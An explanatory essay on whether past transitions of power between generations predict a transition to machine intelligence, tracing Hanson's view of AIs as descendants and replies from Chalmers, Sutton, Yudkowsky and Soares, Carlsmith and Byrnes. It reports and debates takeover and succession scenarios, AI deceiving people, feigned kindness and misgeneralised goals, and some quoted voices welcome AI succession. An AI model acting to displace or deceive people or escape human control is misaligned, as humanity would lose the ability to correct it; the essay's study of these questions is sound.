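# Whether past transitions of power between generations are a good guide to future transitions to machine intelligence

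## The question and where it comes from

The transition to machine intelligence is a possible future shift in which AI systems become more capable than people at most tasks and come to hold most of the power people now hold. Forecasters disagree about whether history contains anything similar enough to learn from. Robin Hanson thinks it does. He is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to the university's page *Robin D. Hanson*. He believes that stronger new generations with values of their own have repeatedly displaced older ones, and that capable machines would be the next such generation.

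Many people who worry about AI reply that machines are a special case. Hanson asks them why the next transition should differ more from past ones, on the dimensions that matter, than past ones differed from each other.

A transition to machine intelligence would be new in some respects, since no earlier generation ran on silicon, but farming and factories were also new when they began. An objection to Hanson therefore has to identify a difference that is larger than those seen in past transitions and that would affect the outcome. He doubts that silicon would affect it. In an April 2023 blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he grants that machines would come from metal and mathematics, whereas children come from sex and parenting, but he wonders whether that can matter very much.

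The wording also puts the burden of proof on whoever sees a break with the past, but critics say it belongs to those who see continuity. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"* reposts an early statement of Hanson's argument and adds a critic's reply. Anyone can call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our "child", the critic wrote, but that gives no reason to treat it as we treat children. In the critic's view, somebody first has to argue that AI systems will resemble descendants in the ways that count. Both demands for proof seem fair, so settling the dispute requires comparing past and future transitions on a particular dimension.

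### What would make the past a good guide

Whether past transitions of power between generations are a good guide to future transitions to machine intelligence depends on what we want to predict. They might help predict how the older side fares, how far values shift, or how fast the change happens, and they could predict one of these well and another badly.

Hanson's April 2023 post contains forecasts about speed, values and how the older side fares. He thinks past trends point to a more than fiftyfold rise in the rate of economic and technical change within a century or so. He says that cultures have changed at rates that roughly track the economy, so he expects values to change much faster too. He hopes that outdated minds could retire to some margin and live off their investments, but he calls such hopes "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years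 would at today's pace. Hanson is therefore more confident using the record to forecast speed and values than to forecast survival, which is the part most people want to know about.

Someone could accept that past transitions are a good guide, and that the next will be no stranger than they were, and still be frightened of it. When *Homo sapiens* spread, the other human species of the time mostly disappeared and, as Hanson puts it in an Info-Tech interview, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, contributed some DNA to the main line. If that episode counts as a past transition, then the near-total loss of the older side has a precedent.

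### Two meanings of "past transition"

Two quite different things go by this name.

One kind of transition is generational turnover, in which younger people ordinarily replace older ones in positions of power every few decades. At twenty-five years per generation, a single line of descent has gone through about four thousand of these transitions in the last hundred thousand years. Each step is small, because children mostly resemble their parents in ability and largely in outlook.

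The other is a growth transition, a rare shift to a much faster rate of economic growth. At a seminar described in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson named the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the three most disruptive transitions in history. In Fox Business's *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next One* (2016), he explained that growth held steady within each age, then jumped to a rate fifty or more times faster in less time than the old economy took to double in size. There are at most three such transitions, or two if we count only shifts from one human economy to another.

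The choice between these meanings changes the forecast. In an interview with Info-Tech, Hanson points out that working people in a rich country could kill the retired and take their property, but they don't. If machines follow this pattern of turnover, humanity can expect something like a pension. When farming arrived, by Hanson's rough estimate in the same interview, about half of the farmers in a newly farmed region were incomers and half were locals who had taken up farming. The incomers displaced those who kept foraging. A forecaster who starts from farming would advise people to join the new economy early, and would promise little to those who can't.

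Generational turnover has happened many times, but the young have never outclassed the old by anything like the margin that people fear from machines. Growth transitions involve jumps closer to that size, but there have been far too few to show what is typical. It is also easy to switch between the two kinds of case within one argument. Hanson uses growth transitions to predict that the new form will come to dominate, and retirees to suggest that the old form could survive the change. He may be right about both, but the second claim needs an argument that the restraint people show towards their elders would persist with a much larger gap in capacity (the total ability of a person, group or civilisation to get things done).

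Hanson links the two meanings, generational turnover and growth transition. In his reposted comment, he argues that if change speeds up while lifespans stay the same or lengthen, each lifetime takes in more change. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson estimates that the economy doubles roughly every fifteen years today, but took roughly a thousand years to double a few centuries ago. Over a sixty-year life, the older economy would have grown by about 4 per cent, while today's would grow sixteenfold. A fast enough growth transition would fit inside the overlap between generations, when an older and a newer one are both alive and can help or harm each other. Turnover and growth transition would then be a single event, and no past case shows what that is like at full scale.

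### How the exchange began

The question began with the philosopher David Chalmers, who gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit and turned it into an article, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of intelligent systems builds a more intelligent one until the result is far beyond human level.

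Chalmers argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries and that AI exceeding human level will follow within decades. Some decades later, AI will be as far above the smartest human as a human is above a mouse. He makes each prediction on the condition that nothing prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the next system.

The journal then gathered 26 commentaries on the article, mostly from philosophers and AI researchers. Hanson, the economist in the group, wrote *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012). He agreed that civilisation's mental capacities will grow enormously within centuries and that beings with more capacity will come into conflict with beings that have less. But he argued that neither point was new, because the growth follows from extending historical trends and such conflicts are common between generations.

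In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers classed three of the commentators as mild sceptics: Hanson, Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz. He thought Hanson had ignored the timing. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three hundred years, which Chalmers judged well short of the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a human. He also objected that the gap in power between advanced AI and humans has no counterpart between the young and the old.

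Hanson made the case again in a comment on another paper, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Both pieces appeared in the 2013 anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor, Søraker and Steinhart. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that a machine superior to humans in science, manufacturing and strategy might destroy what humans value as a side effect of pursuing other goals, unless someone had specifically programmed it to preserve those things. Hanson quoted the warning but replaced its references to machines and AI with "descendants". He then told readers about the change because he wanted them to notice that the worry still made sense. The critic who later reposted the comment was confident that Muehlhauser and Salamon would reject this account of their position.

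Hanson returned to the argument in 2023, when ChatGPT had made capable machines easier to picture. Besides the April post, he wrote *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) for the magazine Quillette. In it he insists that human-level AIs will be our descendants, while other people picture a rival species arriving from elsewhere. He also recorded long conversations with the AI researcher Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Lantz paraphrases these conversations. Hanson expressed the same view in the 2026 Info-Tech interview.

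### Terms that carry the dispute

Hanson's argument depends mostly on the word *descendant*, which he uses for anything, biological or artificial, that originates from us and whose form and details resemble ours. He told Info-Tech that he means the word literally, as in the theory of natural selection, where a descendant is a later thing that shares features with you because you caused it to have them. Most people use the word more narrowly, which causes some of the disagreement.

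A *reference class* is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. Candidates here include transitions from parents to children and from one economic era to the next. Hanson has also compared controlling advanced AI to controlling a large organisation. A critic replies in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that AI will become much more intelligent than any organisation of humans, so success in controlling organisations tells us very little about controlling AI. Chalmers briefly mentions encounters between invading and indigenous societies. The choice of reference class largely determines the forecast, and forecasters have no agreed procedure for making that choice.

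*Alignment* is the extent to which an AI system tries to do what its makers or users want, or shares their values. These are different things, since an assistant can be obedient without sharing any of its owner's values. Hanson also applies the term to people. In the April post, he says that our human descendants will probably hold values far from ours, and so they will be unaligned too. The usual name for this process is *value drift*, which means change over time in what people or their successors care about, whatever the cause.

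A *brain emulation* is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. Hanson calls it an "em" and wrote a book, *The Age of Em*, about a society of them. Around the time the book came out, he thought emulations were a good guess for the source of the next great transition, according to MIT IDE. He now tells Info-Tech that they will not obviously be the first kind of human-level AI. This matters because an emulation would start out with the values of its human original. One reader of the reposted comment objected that the builders of other AI systems, unlike those of emulations, have to get human values into the machine somehow. Conclusions about emulations may therefore not hold for other kinds of AI.

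*Sudden takeoff*, or "foom", is a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it becomes more powerful than everyone else. Hanson debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who takes the scenario very seriously, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) published their debate as a book. Hanson finds the speed implausible, but he concedes in the April post that a lone AI would be less likely than a world that changes as a whole to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans. Part of the disagreement over whether history is a guide is therefore about whether takeoff will be sudden.

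### Where the two sides part

Hanson argues that machines which outgrow us would be one more generation of descendants, and that past transitions between generations are the best available guide to how the transition to them will go. His critics say that machines could differ from us in power and values more than any earlier generation differed from the one before it, so the past offers little reassurance.

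They disagree on these points:

- How much two or three growth transitions can show about the next one, including how long it would take.
- How the losers of past transitions fared, and whether their fate should comfort anyone.
- How far values move. Grace suspects that a core of human values has hardly changed, while Hanson thinks that values have changed across nearly every part of life.
- Whether law would protect the weaker side. Aaronson told Hanson that this might be their clearest disagreement: he takes shared values to be fundamental, and Hanson puts more weight on law and property.
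- Whether someone who accepts strange values in their grandchildren must accept them in machines. Mowshowitz says openly that he holds machines to a stricter standard, and that he is right to.

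## The case that machines are one more generation

Hanson argues that what people fear from AI is what older generations have always had to fear from younger ones, and that machines will inherit enough from us to count as our heirs. Someone could accept the first claim and still reject the second.

### The argument in steps

Put together, Hanson's commentary on Chalmers and his reposted comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon give this argument about fear:

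1. Our total capacity has grown over the very long run.
2. The growth has sped up, mostly in a few big jumps, such as the coming of farming and of industry.
3. Values, as people express them in words and deeds, have also changed, and they changed faster when capacity grew faster.
4. Lifespans have stayed the same or lengthened.
5. Each lifetime therefore takes in more change, and generations that overlap differ more in both capacity and values.
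6. When a stronger generation and a weaker one want different things, they can come into conflict, and the stronger one can get its way.
7. People who fear AI fear a conflict of this kind. Their reasons would be just as good if the stronger side were flesh instead of metal, or if its strength were physical instead of mental.

The evidence for the speed-up comes from growth transitions, but the conclusion is about generational turnover.

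The growth of capacity is the best documented part of the case. Hanson means the capacity of a whole civilisation, including its thinking, and he says that useful innovations accumulated first in our genes and later in our culture and surroundings. He claims that we are already as far beyond our ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago by that measure, on many mental tasks, as they were beyond a mouse. Chalmers had used the mouse to describe a gap between individual minds. Hanson answers that the benefits Chalmers hopes for, such as cures for disease and an end to poverty, depend on what a civilisation can do, not on what one brain can do alone.

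But a conflict between generations depends on how capacity is divided between them, which the total doesn't measure. A retired person today uses the same hospitals and search engines as a thirty-year-old, so capacity could multiply without the old falling behind. Hanson answers that unless everyone becomes equally superintelligent, newer generations will have more ability than older ones. If machines remain tools, though, the old can own them just as the young can. His argument therefore seems to apply best to AI systems that act on their own account, which are the ones that worry people most.

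Economic output has a unit, so faster change in it leads to wider gaps between generations almost by arithmetic. Values have no unit, and in 2012 Hanson offered no measurements to show that they change faster when the economy does. He said only that genes carried many of the older changes and that culture carries most of the recent ones. The claim that change in values is speeding up is the least secure premise, and the fears about AI depend heavily on it.

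Hanson describes two kinds of conflict between generations. Overlapping generations compete for resources. Infants begin life at the mercy of adults, and old people lose strength just as they face successors who may be abler than they ever were. In the extreme, he writes, a new generation might exterminate an old one. People evolved sympathy for infants and elderly kin, but have still killed both in severe shortages.

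Generations also disagree about how the young should live. Older people want the young to honour them and to stay loyal to a clan, religion or nation. Hanson thinks most of our ancestors from a few centuries ago would dislike how we have treated the loyalties they passed down.

Hanson then sorts Chalmers's worries into these two kinds. Chalmers saw four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves. He preferred integration. In Hanson's reading, Chalmers belongs to an older generation that would accept neither a retirement community nor life among more capable young people, and that always wants to be the most capable generation. This reading is a little unkind, because Chalmers's list also includes extinction, which people could object to for reasons other than pride.

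### Replacing one word

Hanson's shortest argument that the fears about AI apply to descendants in general is a rewording of Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning. They had written that humans could not bargain with superior machines because humans would have nothing to offer that the machines could not produce better themselves. Hanson replaces "AI risk" with "descendant risk", and "humans" with "we" and "us". The central sentence then begins "Unless a [descendant] is specifically programmed to preserve what [we] value", and ends with the descendant incidentally destroying those things and us.

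The rewritten passage still makes sense. A valid argument stays valid when one term replaces another throughout, so Muehlhauser and Salamon's reasoning doesn't rest on a prejudice against machines. Anyone who accepts it should also fear human descendants who are powerful enough and different enough. The passage would also make sense with "invaders" or "a rival empire", because it describes the danger from any nearby party with great power and different aims.

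But substituting a new term can make a true premise false, so someone has to check the premises again. Hanson kept the word "programmed," which fits children badly. Nobody programs them, yet most grow up caring about many of the things their parents care about, including their parents. Children usually meet the condition after "unless" on their own, but the two sides disagree about whether anyone can make machines meet it. By swapping the terms, Hanson assumes that the two cases are similarly likely to go wrong, which is the conclusion he needs.

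Thinking of machines as descendants also makes the proposed remedy look worse. Muehlhauser and Salamon preferred AI with a transparent design and a clearly defined utility function, meaning an explicit rule for scoring outcomes. They were wary even of brain emulations, because a copied brain may have no obvious place to write desirable goals. They wanted progress to slow until someone had solved the problem. This sounds like careful engineering when applied to AI but like brainwashing when applied to descendants, and Hanson calls people who want it "value totalitarians". He doubts that the plan is feasible, since transparent AI would have to come early and work efficiently. Every team would also have to agree on good values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop the rest. Even so, he admits that the approach belongs among the possible responses.

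The critic who reposted the comment replied to the charge of brainwashing that developers have to build some kind of AI, and if choosing a friendly design brainwashes the machine into friendliness, then choosing an unfriendly one brainwashes it into unfriendliness. This seems right. A child whose parents decline to indoctrinate it still has human inclinations, but a developer who declines to choose a machine's values has still chosen a training process that will produce some. The reply doesn't address Hanson's separate worry about the global power needed to stop other teams.

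### A default future without AI

Hanson repeated the argument in an April 2023 post without relying on anyone else's text. He asked readers to leave out AI and consider only a very flexible human culture that keeps pace with a much faster economy. He concluded that "our default future was never going to be aligned".

He grants that a sudden takeoff would differ from this default future in how the descendants are made, how fast the change comes, and how safe the property of obsolete humans would be. He doubts that how descendants are made matters much, and being made of metal is probably harmless in itself. But machines would also have no parenting, which is one way values pass from old to young. The difference in speed is one of degree, and his own argument already treats speed as the source of the trouble. The safety of property more directly affects whether older people survive.

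Many readers told Hanson that they worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans, because humans would still share more of their values. Hanson replied that they couldn't explain much about why. He added that their view implies that human descendants must be far less likely than AI to kill earlier generations, even if culture speeds up enormously, and he asked readers to consider how sure they were of that.

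Most people could fairly say that they are quite sure about the next generation or two. Hanson himself observes that workers in rich countries leave the retired alone. It is harder to be sure about human descendants after the equivalent of thousands of years of cultural change, and here his question has some force. But it makes the human future look more dangerous without making the machine future look any safer.

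He had been more open to differences in his earlier commentary on Chalmers, where he invited people to look for interesting ways future conflicts between generations might differ from past ones and suggested some himself. Longer lives and faster growth could put more generations on Earth at once, with wider gaps in peak ability. If people could copy minds directly instead of raising new ones from infancy, the new generation's values might stay closer to the old one's. If designers could write values into a mind openly and explicitly, indoctrination might become easier and more reliable.

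These concessions are brief and come at the end of the commentary, but they are important. Longer lives and faster growth would make conflict worse, and Hanson predicts faster growth. His critics could accept his whole account of the past and still argue that the next gap between generations will be too wide for the old arrangements to hold. Copied minds and explicit values would make conflict milder, but only if developers build machines of that sort. Today's language models are neither copies of particular people nor programs with a list of values. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and the other part of Hanson's case concerns whether that resembles inheritance.

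### Why machines would be heirs

Hanson gives his fullest account of inheritance in his 2023 "mind children" essay for Quillette. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. DNA did nearly all of this coding for billions of years, but in humans, he says, culture has done most of it for at least the last ten thousand years.

People now want AI systems that can live and work among them, so developers give them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, markets, law and democracy. When AI systems help build better ones, they will tend to pass these features on. They will carry our genes in his broad sense, and so they are our descendants.

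The definition is odd but consistent. Adopted children, converts and students receive a great deal from people who gave them no DNA, and it would be strange to say they inherit nothing. But descent in this sense comes in degrees. A machine could pick up our languages, jokes and laws and still lack whatever makes most people unwilling to hurt a grandparent. We can call it a descendant without knowing how much it has inherited, or which parts.

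In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson gives an economic reason to expect machines to inherit a good deal from humans. He argues that the roles in our economy are roughly suited to humans, so companies will design AI systems to think and act in roughly human ways to fill them. He concedes that the resemblance won't be exact, and that a machine might behave strangely in unusual situations or deceive people when it can get away with it. But he says humans do these things too, which is why we test and monitor one another.

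This argument is reasonable for the first machines to enter the workforce, but weaker for machines designed by other machines for an economy with fewer people in it. One of Hanson's readers asked him why any kindness towards humans would survive ten generations of brutal selection among AI systems. A machine could benefit from pretending to be kind, while real kindness might make it miss valuable opportunities.

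In the same essay, Hanson says that he sees brain emulations as far more human than other kinds of AI, and that they would therefore undercut many fears. This fits his view that the material is unimportant, since an emulation runs on a computer. It also shows that he doesn't regard all artificial descendants as equally close, because how a mind came to be and how much of a human mind it contains matter to him too.

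Hanson supports the idea that AIs are our descendants by comparing AI to space settlement. Suppose someone argued that nobody should ever leave Earth, because space is bigger, and people living there would eventually dominate Earth and might kill everyone on it. Hanson thinks this is a mistake because, until anyone lives in space, there are no sides to favour, only two places where our descendants could go. Once people live in both places, each group might sensibly favour its own side. He sees AI in the same way, as descendants spreading into a space of possible minds. He also argues that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even strange ones.

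Hanson adds in brackets that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to do badly in space. Applied to AI, this exception covers a great many people. Anyone who expects their biological grandchildren to lose out in an economy of machines has the same reason for hostility, even before the machines exist.

### Moravec and Sutton on succession

Hanson credits the phrase "mind children" to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec described a world in which the human race has been swept away by cultural change, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Like Hanson, he began by observing that a growing share of what humans inherit lies outside our DNA, in brains, libraries and computers. Machines already help maintain this culture. Once they can maintain, reproduce and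 improve themselves without us, Moravec wrote, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next and no longer need human bodies, a change he called a genetic takeover.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) imagined people keeping their mind children in service rather than setting them free. Human voters would tax fully automated companies and spend the money on pensions. The retirement age would fall towards birth, until nearly everyone lived on what he called "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Robots would have no vote, and he expected few qualms about keeping even very superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage". He reasoned that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, but engineers could build a robot that enjoys the role. They would also build laws into its character.

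Hanson's advice in his Quillette essay on reasonable fears is almost the opposite. He warns against enslaving any AI that might resent it, because a revolt could be very destructive and would badly damage relations with our descendants. Both men consider machines our offspring but disagree about whether to free them, so that view doesn't by itself settle how to treat a machine.

The comfortable retirement Moravec described for humans also has a limit. On Earth, taxes and built-in laws restrain the machines. Farther out in the solar system, companies that have lost their human customers redesign themselves, and the laws stop constraining them. Moravec thought many of these beings would stay decent, because very long-lived beings have reputations to protect. But he warned that humans who stay too long on slow Earth before transforming themselves may routinely get "eaten", with their matter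 and useful thoughts reorganised to serve someone else's goals.

Richard Sutton makes a similar case for succession in Patel and Sutton's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton helped to found modern reinforcement learning, a method of training machines through trial and reward, and has won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. He argues from four premises: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans enhanced by technology.

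He made the same points that month in a keynote in Shanghai, where he urged people to embrace the change with "courage, pride and a sense of adventure", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good" at an event in Singapore. He was more careful with Patel and acknowledged that succession could go badly.

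Sutton supports Hanson's conclusion that machines will prevail, but he undermines the claim that they are one more generation. He thinks we are moving from an age of replication to an age of design. People make children without understanding how a child's intelligence works, but he says we will understand the minds we design and so can change them in new ways and at new speeds. He ranks this shift among the great stages of the universe, with the appearance of stars, planets and life. A change that large would not resemble the ordinary turnover between parents and children. Patel doubted that we fully understand these minds, and he spoke of handing them great power very quickly.

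Hanson and Sutton also differ over what makes a machine our offspring. Hanson insists that AI systems are literally our descendants. Sutton says it feels to him like a choice: we could call them our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or we could say they are not us and be horrified. If it is a choice, we can't infer how we ought to feel about machines from their being our offspring.

Patel accepted the comparison with future humans but did not find it reassuring. Nazis were human, he said, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry a great deal about handing over power. Hanson makes the same substitution for the opposite purpose. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over atom bombs or governments, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present world is bad enough. He added that change should be voluntary, not imposed.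 This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because people who object to an inevitable succession cannot decline it.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a warning about superhuman AI. Hanson (2025) paraphrases their argument in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* They think you can't predict much about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how selection or training shaped it. For example, nobody would have predicted from evolution that humans would enjoy ice cream or sex with contraception. They conclude that we can't predict what today's AI systems will want once they are powerful, and that most of the things these systems might want would lead them to kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares also think joy is rare among possible minds, so the machines that replaced us would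 probably have little of it.

Hanson objects that this proves far too much. Selection and training will change human descendants too, so by the same reasoning those descendants would turn out joyless and kill anyone weaker. Some people replied that AI will change faster. Hanson answered that human culture will also change quickly, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter more than the number of events the creatures themselves live through. But clock time matters a lot to people who have to live alongside much faster minds, because it determines how long they have to respond. Others replied that human desires are harder to reshape than a machine's. Hanson sees much less difference, since culture already reshapes people a great deal.

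He also doubts that joy is rare, that training gives no evidence about later behaviour, and that humans lose all influence after an early point. People might instead spend a long period watching what AI systems do and rewarding the behaviour they like.

One of the book's authors replied in the comments that valuable things survive because creatures who love them deliberately make other creatures who love them. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, but a knowledgeable designer can still improve one, while random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. Hanson asked whether knowledgeable changes would be easier to make in human descendants than in AI.

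The answer depends largely on whether human values are carried by DNA or by culture. If DNA carries most of them, human descendants will keep them without anyone's help, and machines won't have them. If culture does, human descendants could lose them, and machines that learn from our culture could acquire them. At the end of his review, Hanson says he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture is minor compared with DNA.

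Hanson's *AI Is Acceleration* (February 2026) extends the argument to most complaints about AI, which he says are complaints about the future that AI might only bring sooner. One of his seven examples is that new technology has always used resources and bothered the neighbours, as data centres do now. Another is that we have never known which physical systems are conscious, so any change to our bodies or surroundings has carried some risk of ending consciousness. He also says that descendants have consistently gained ability relative to their living ancestors, become able to win most conflicts with them, and changed values against their ancestors' wishes. The ancestors have typically made great sacrifices for them anyway. He expects the same with AI, and says that preventing it would take "unprecedented powers over descendants", which makes controlling AI the new proposal.

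Hanson (2026) addresses those people directly in *This Time Is Always Different*, a post from the middle of 2026. He compares AI with all the big changes of the last few centuries, a wider set of cases than the generational turnovers and growth transitions he used before. He says that most of these changes were unprecedented in some respect, and that most people who now want to pause AI welcomed some of them. He adds that regions that blocked big changes have done badly on average. Before resisting AI, he wants concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually bad compared with that record.

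He then considers the ways people say AI differs from past changes. He rejects the ideas that AI is a new alien species, that AI systems will merge into a single agent, and that the change can't be forecast. He accepts other differences as possible, such as greater intelligence, faster change, or minds without DNA, but doesn't see why they would put AI in a different class from other big changes. He would use insurance to deal with job losses and legal liability as a modest deterrent to worse scenarios. He also says that a committee powerful enough to enforce a global pause would itself be frightening, and that we would learn little during a pause because most of what we know about AI comes from using it.

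Hanson's readers found weaknesses in the record he relies on. One suggested that when the opponents of a change are right, they usually win and the change never happens, so the changes that went ahead look better than the full set people proposed. Another observed that the evidence about blocking comes from regions that fell behind their neighbours. A global pause would leave no neighbour to fall behind. Hanson named nuclear energy when asked for a change that opponents had blocked indefinitely. A reader replied that several countries run dozens of reactors, and Hanson answered that nuclear energy's potential had been vastly larger.

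He also now thinks our world is going bad because of too many big cultural changes, and on the podcast The Trajectory he warned that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present order. He still doesn't want to block changes, since he sees little prospect of slowing change overall. But someone who believes recent cultural change has gone wrong has less reason to trust the next big change.

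In the post, Hanson says we should treat AI systems as descendants, not as rivals who already exist beside us. He thinks we owe them the indulgence we usually show to descendants, who will differ from us, disagree with us and win their conflicts with us. He says AI systems are inheriting our values from our writing, including some respect for ancestors. He accepts that these descendants might kill their ancestors but calls it "hardly something to expect".

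A reader asked why not, since the history of evolution is full of such cases. Hanson replied that expecting an event means giving it more than a 50 per cent chance, and that a history full of such cases doesn't meet that standard. By that definition, someone who puts the chance at 30 per cent doesn't expect the event either, but could still think that chance is a very good reason for a pause.

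## The case that machines are not a generation

Hanson's critics agree that younger people have always replaced older ones, but they deny that machines are the next generation. Most of their objections concern generational turnover, because the comparison with parents and children makes the arrival of machines sound normal.

### Whether the word "descendant" fits

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Hanson with the examples of a computer virus and a nuclear weapon design. In his reply below the *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he asked for a specific argument that AI systems will be like descendants "on the dimensions that matter".

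Hanson's definition partly answers this objection, because it requires resemblance as well as origin, and a bomb design hardly resembles us. But people are right to delete phishing emails, even though these do resemble us in using human language and reflecting a shrewd idea of what people want.

Bensinger also pointed out that developers, unlike parents, can decide at least to some extent how much their creations resemble descendants. He asked why developers who could build either a sentient system or one that feels nothing would have to build the sentient one. He agrees that nobody should mistreat a sentient machine. But that duty applies once the machine exists, and developers with limited resources first have to decide what to make. Hanson's claim that AIs are our descendants is therefore partly a forecast of what developers will choose to build.

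One reader objected that early versions of a technology have to be simple, so the first advanced AI might pursue a single crude goal just because that takes less code. If so, developers would have less choice than Bensinger assumed, but their first machines would be even less like children.

Another reader thought Hanson had underestimated how many kinds of mind are possible. Human generations disagree about which god to believe in, whether to kill their enemies, and who those enemies are. The reader jokingly called these differences relatively trivial compared with a disagreement about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Human values could change faster and faster without ever producing a disagreement that large.

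The same reader observed that people have not typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Healthy adults have always had the ability, at least against the frail, but some mixture of affection, habit and law has stopped them. The record of past generations is therefore good evidence about creatures with human feelings who live under human law, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

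Hanson might reply that machines will not differ from us that much. The reader anticipated this and said that the dispute would then be about facts, not philosophy. That seems right, because whether people should feel reassured depends on whether machines will have roughly human values, not on whether we call them descendants.

### Carlsmith's reconstruction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also concludes that the facts decide the matter. In an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", he examines Hanson's charge that people who fear AI are "othering" it, which means treating it as an outsider because it is different. Carlsmith reconstructs the charge in three steps:

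1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
2. Neither of these beliefs is true.
3. The extra fear of AIs is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Carlsmith thinks the argument depends mainly on its second step. He grants that some fear of difference is prejudice, and that people have often mistaken harmless strangers for murderous ones. But if Bob differs from you in that he likes to murder, you aren't a bigot for worrying when he gains power. Carlsmith adds that prejudice against silicon poorly explains the fear of machines, since Yudkowsky and others who share his views are generally happy to care about the welfare of machines that can feel.

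The second step also doesn't give the third enough support. People can overestimate the danger from AI for many reasons besides prejudice. Hanson's evidence for prejudice is that his readers couldn't explain much about their greater fear of machines, but people are often bad at explaining beliefs that turn out to be sound.

Hanson defends the second step by arguing that people underestimate both how similar AIs will be to us and how different future humans will be.

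For AIs, he relies on the human roles that companies will design them to fill, and on law and social pressure to restrain them. Carlsmith finds this "under-argued". In his view, Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will share human values. (He also doubts that the law would still protect people if AIs held most of the hard power.)

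An employer mostly sees whether the work gets done. A devoted employee and one waiting for a chance to rob the safe can behave identically for years, and the economy has work for both. We have other reasons to think would-be robbers are rare among human employees, but training a machine to do a job well doesn't give us those reasons for machines.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more technical reason for doubt. He is responding to a book chapter by Sutton and David Silver, who expect a new generation of AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience. Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will in many ways be more like MuZero, a 2019 program that mastered games by playing them, than like today's language models. But he strongly disagrees with Sutton and Silver's suggestion that researchers already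 know, at least in outline, how to make such systems obey people or care about them.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that part of the difficulty is that developers would have to specify what these systems get rewarded for in code, not in ordinary language. He expects serious failures as a result. A system might also learn a goal that fitted its training but wasn't what its developers intended. Its ability to keep learning on its own would bring further problems.

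Hanson's claim that machines are our heirs depends on their absorbing human culture. A system that learned mostly by its own trial and error would probably absorb less of it. Sutton welcomes machines as successors, but the kind he expects may inherit less from us than current language models do.

Hanson has conceded that AI systems other than brain emulations could in principle hold any values. In a passage that came up in a discussion with the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, he based his argument on these systems' human roles only for the shorter run. He still didn't see why anyone worried about value drift should focus on AI.

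Carlsmith is more interested in the other half of Hanson's defence, the claim that future humans will differ greatly from us. He accepts that human values have changed a lot and would keep changing without AI. But he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks, or hunter-gatherers, would be by our values *on reflection*, after understanding our reasons and thinking them through.

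His example is Aristotle, who defended slavery. On one traditional account, if someone explained to Aristotle why no one is by nature another person's property, he would come to agree. The gap between his values and ours would then be partly a gap in understanding, and smaller than it looks. Hanson thinks competition, chance and economic change moved our values and that reason had little to do with it, so on his view Aristotle might hear our arguments and still be appalled.

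Nobody can test whether Aristotle would have accepted modern values after enough thought, but the answer affects how reassuring the human record is. If most past changes in values were improvements that earlier people would have accepted on reflection, human descendants are much less of a risk than Hanson suggests, and the contrast with machines is sharper. If Hanson is right about what caused those changes, the human future is also alarming, and Carlsmith thinks people then face an uncomfortable question about how far to control their descendants' values.

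### Mistakes that later generations can't fix

Parents leave the world to their children without knowing what the children will do with it. In a discussion of Sutton's ideas, a reader told Byrnes that they were happy to do this only if the next generation of humans lacked the technology to do something irreversible.

Generational turnover seems safe partly because each generation is itself replaced. A generation that ruins its economy or puts a tyrant in power usually leaves successors who can repair some of the damage, so people don't need to trust their children completely. A generation of machines that took permanent control would remove that protection, even if its values were only slightly wrong.

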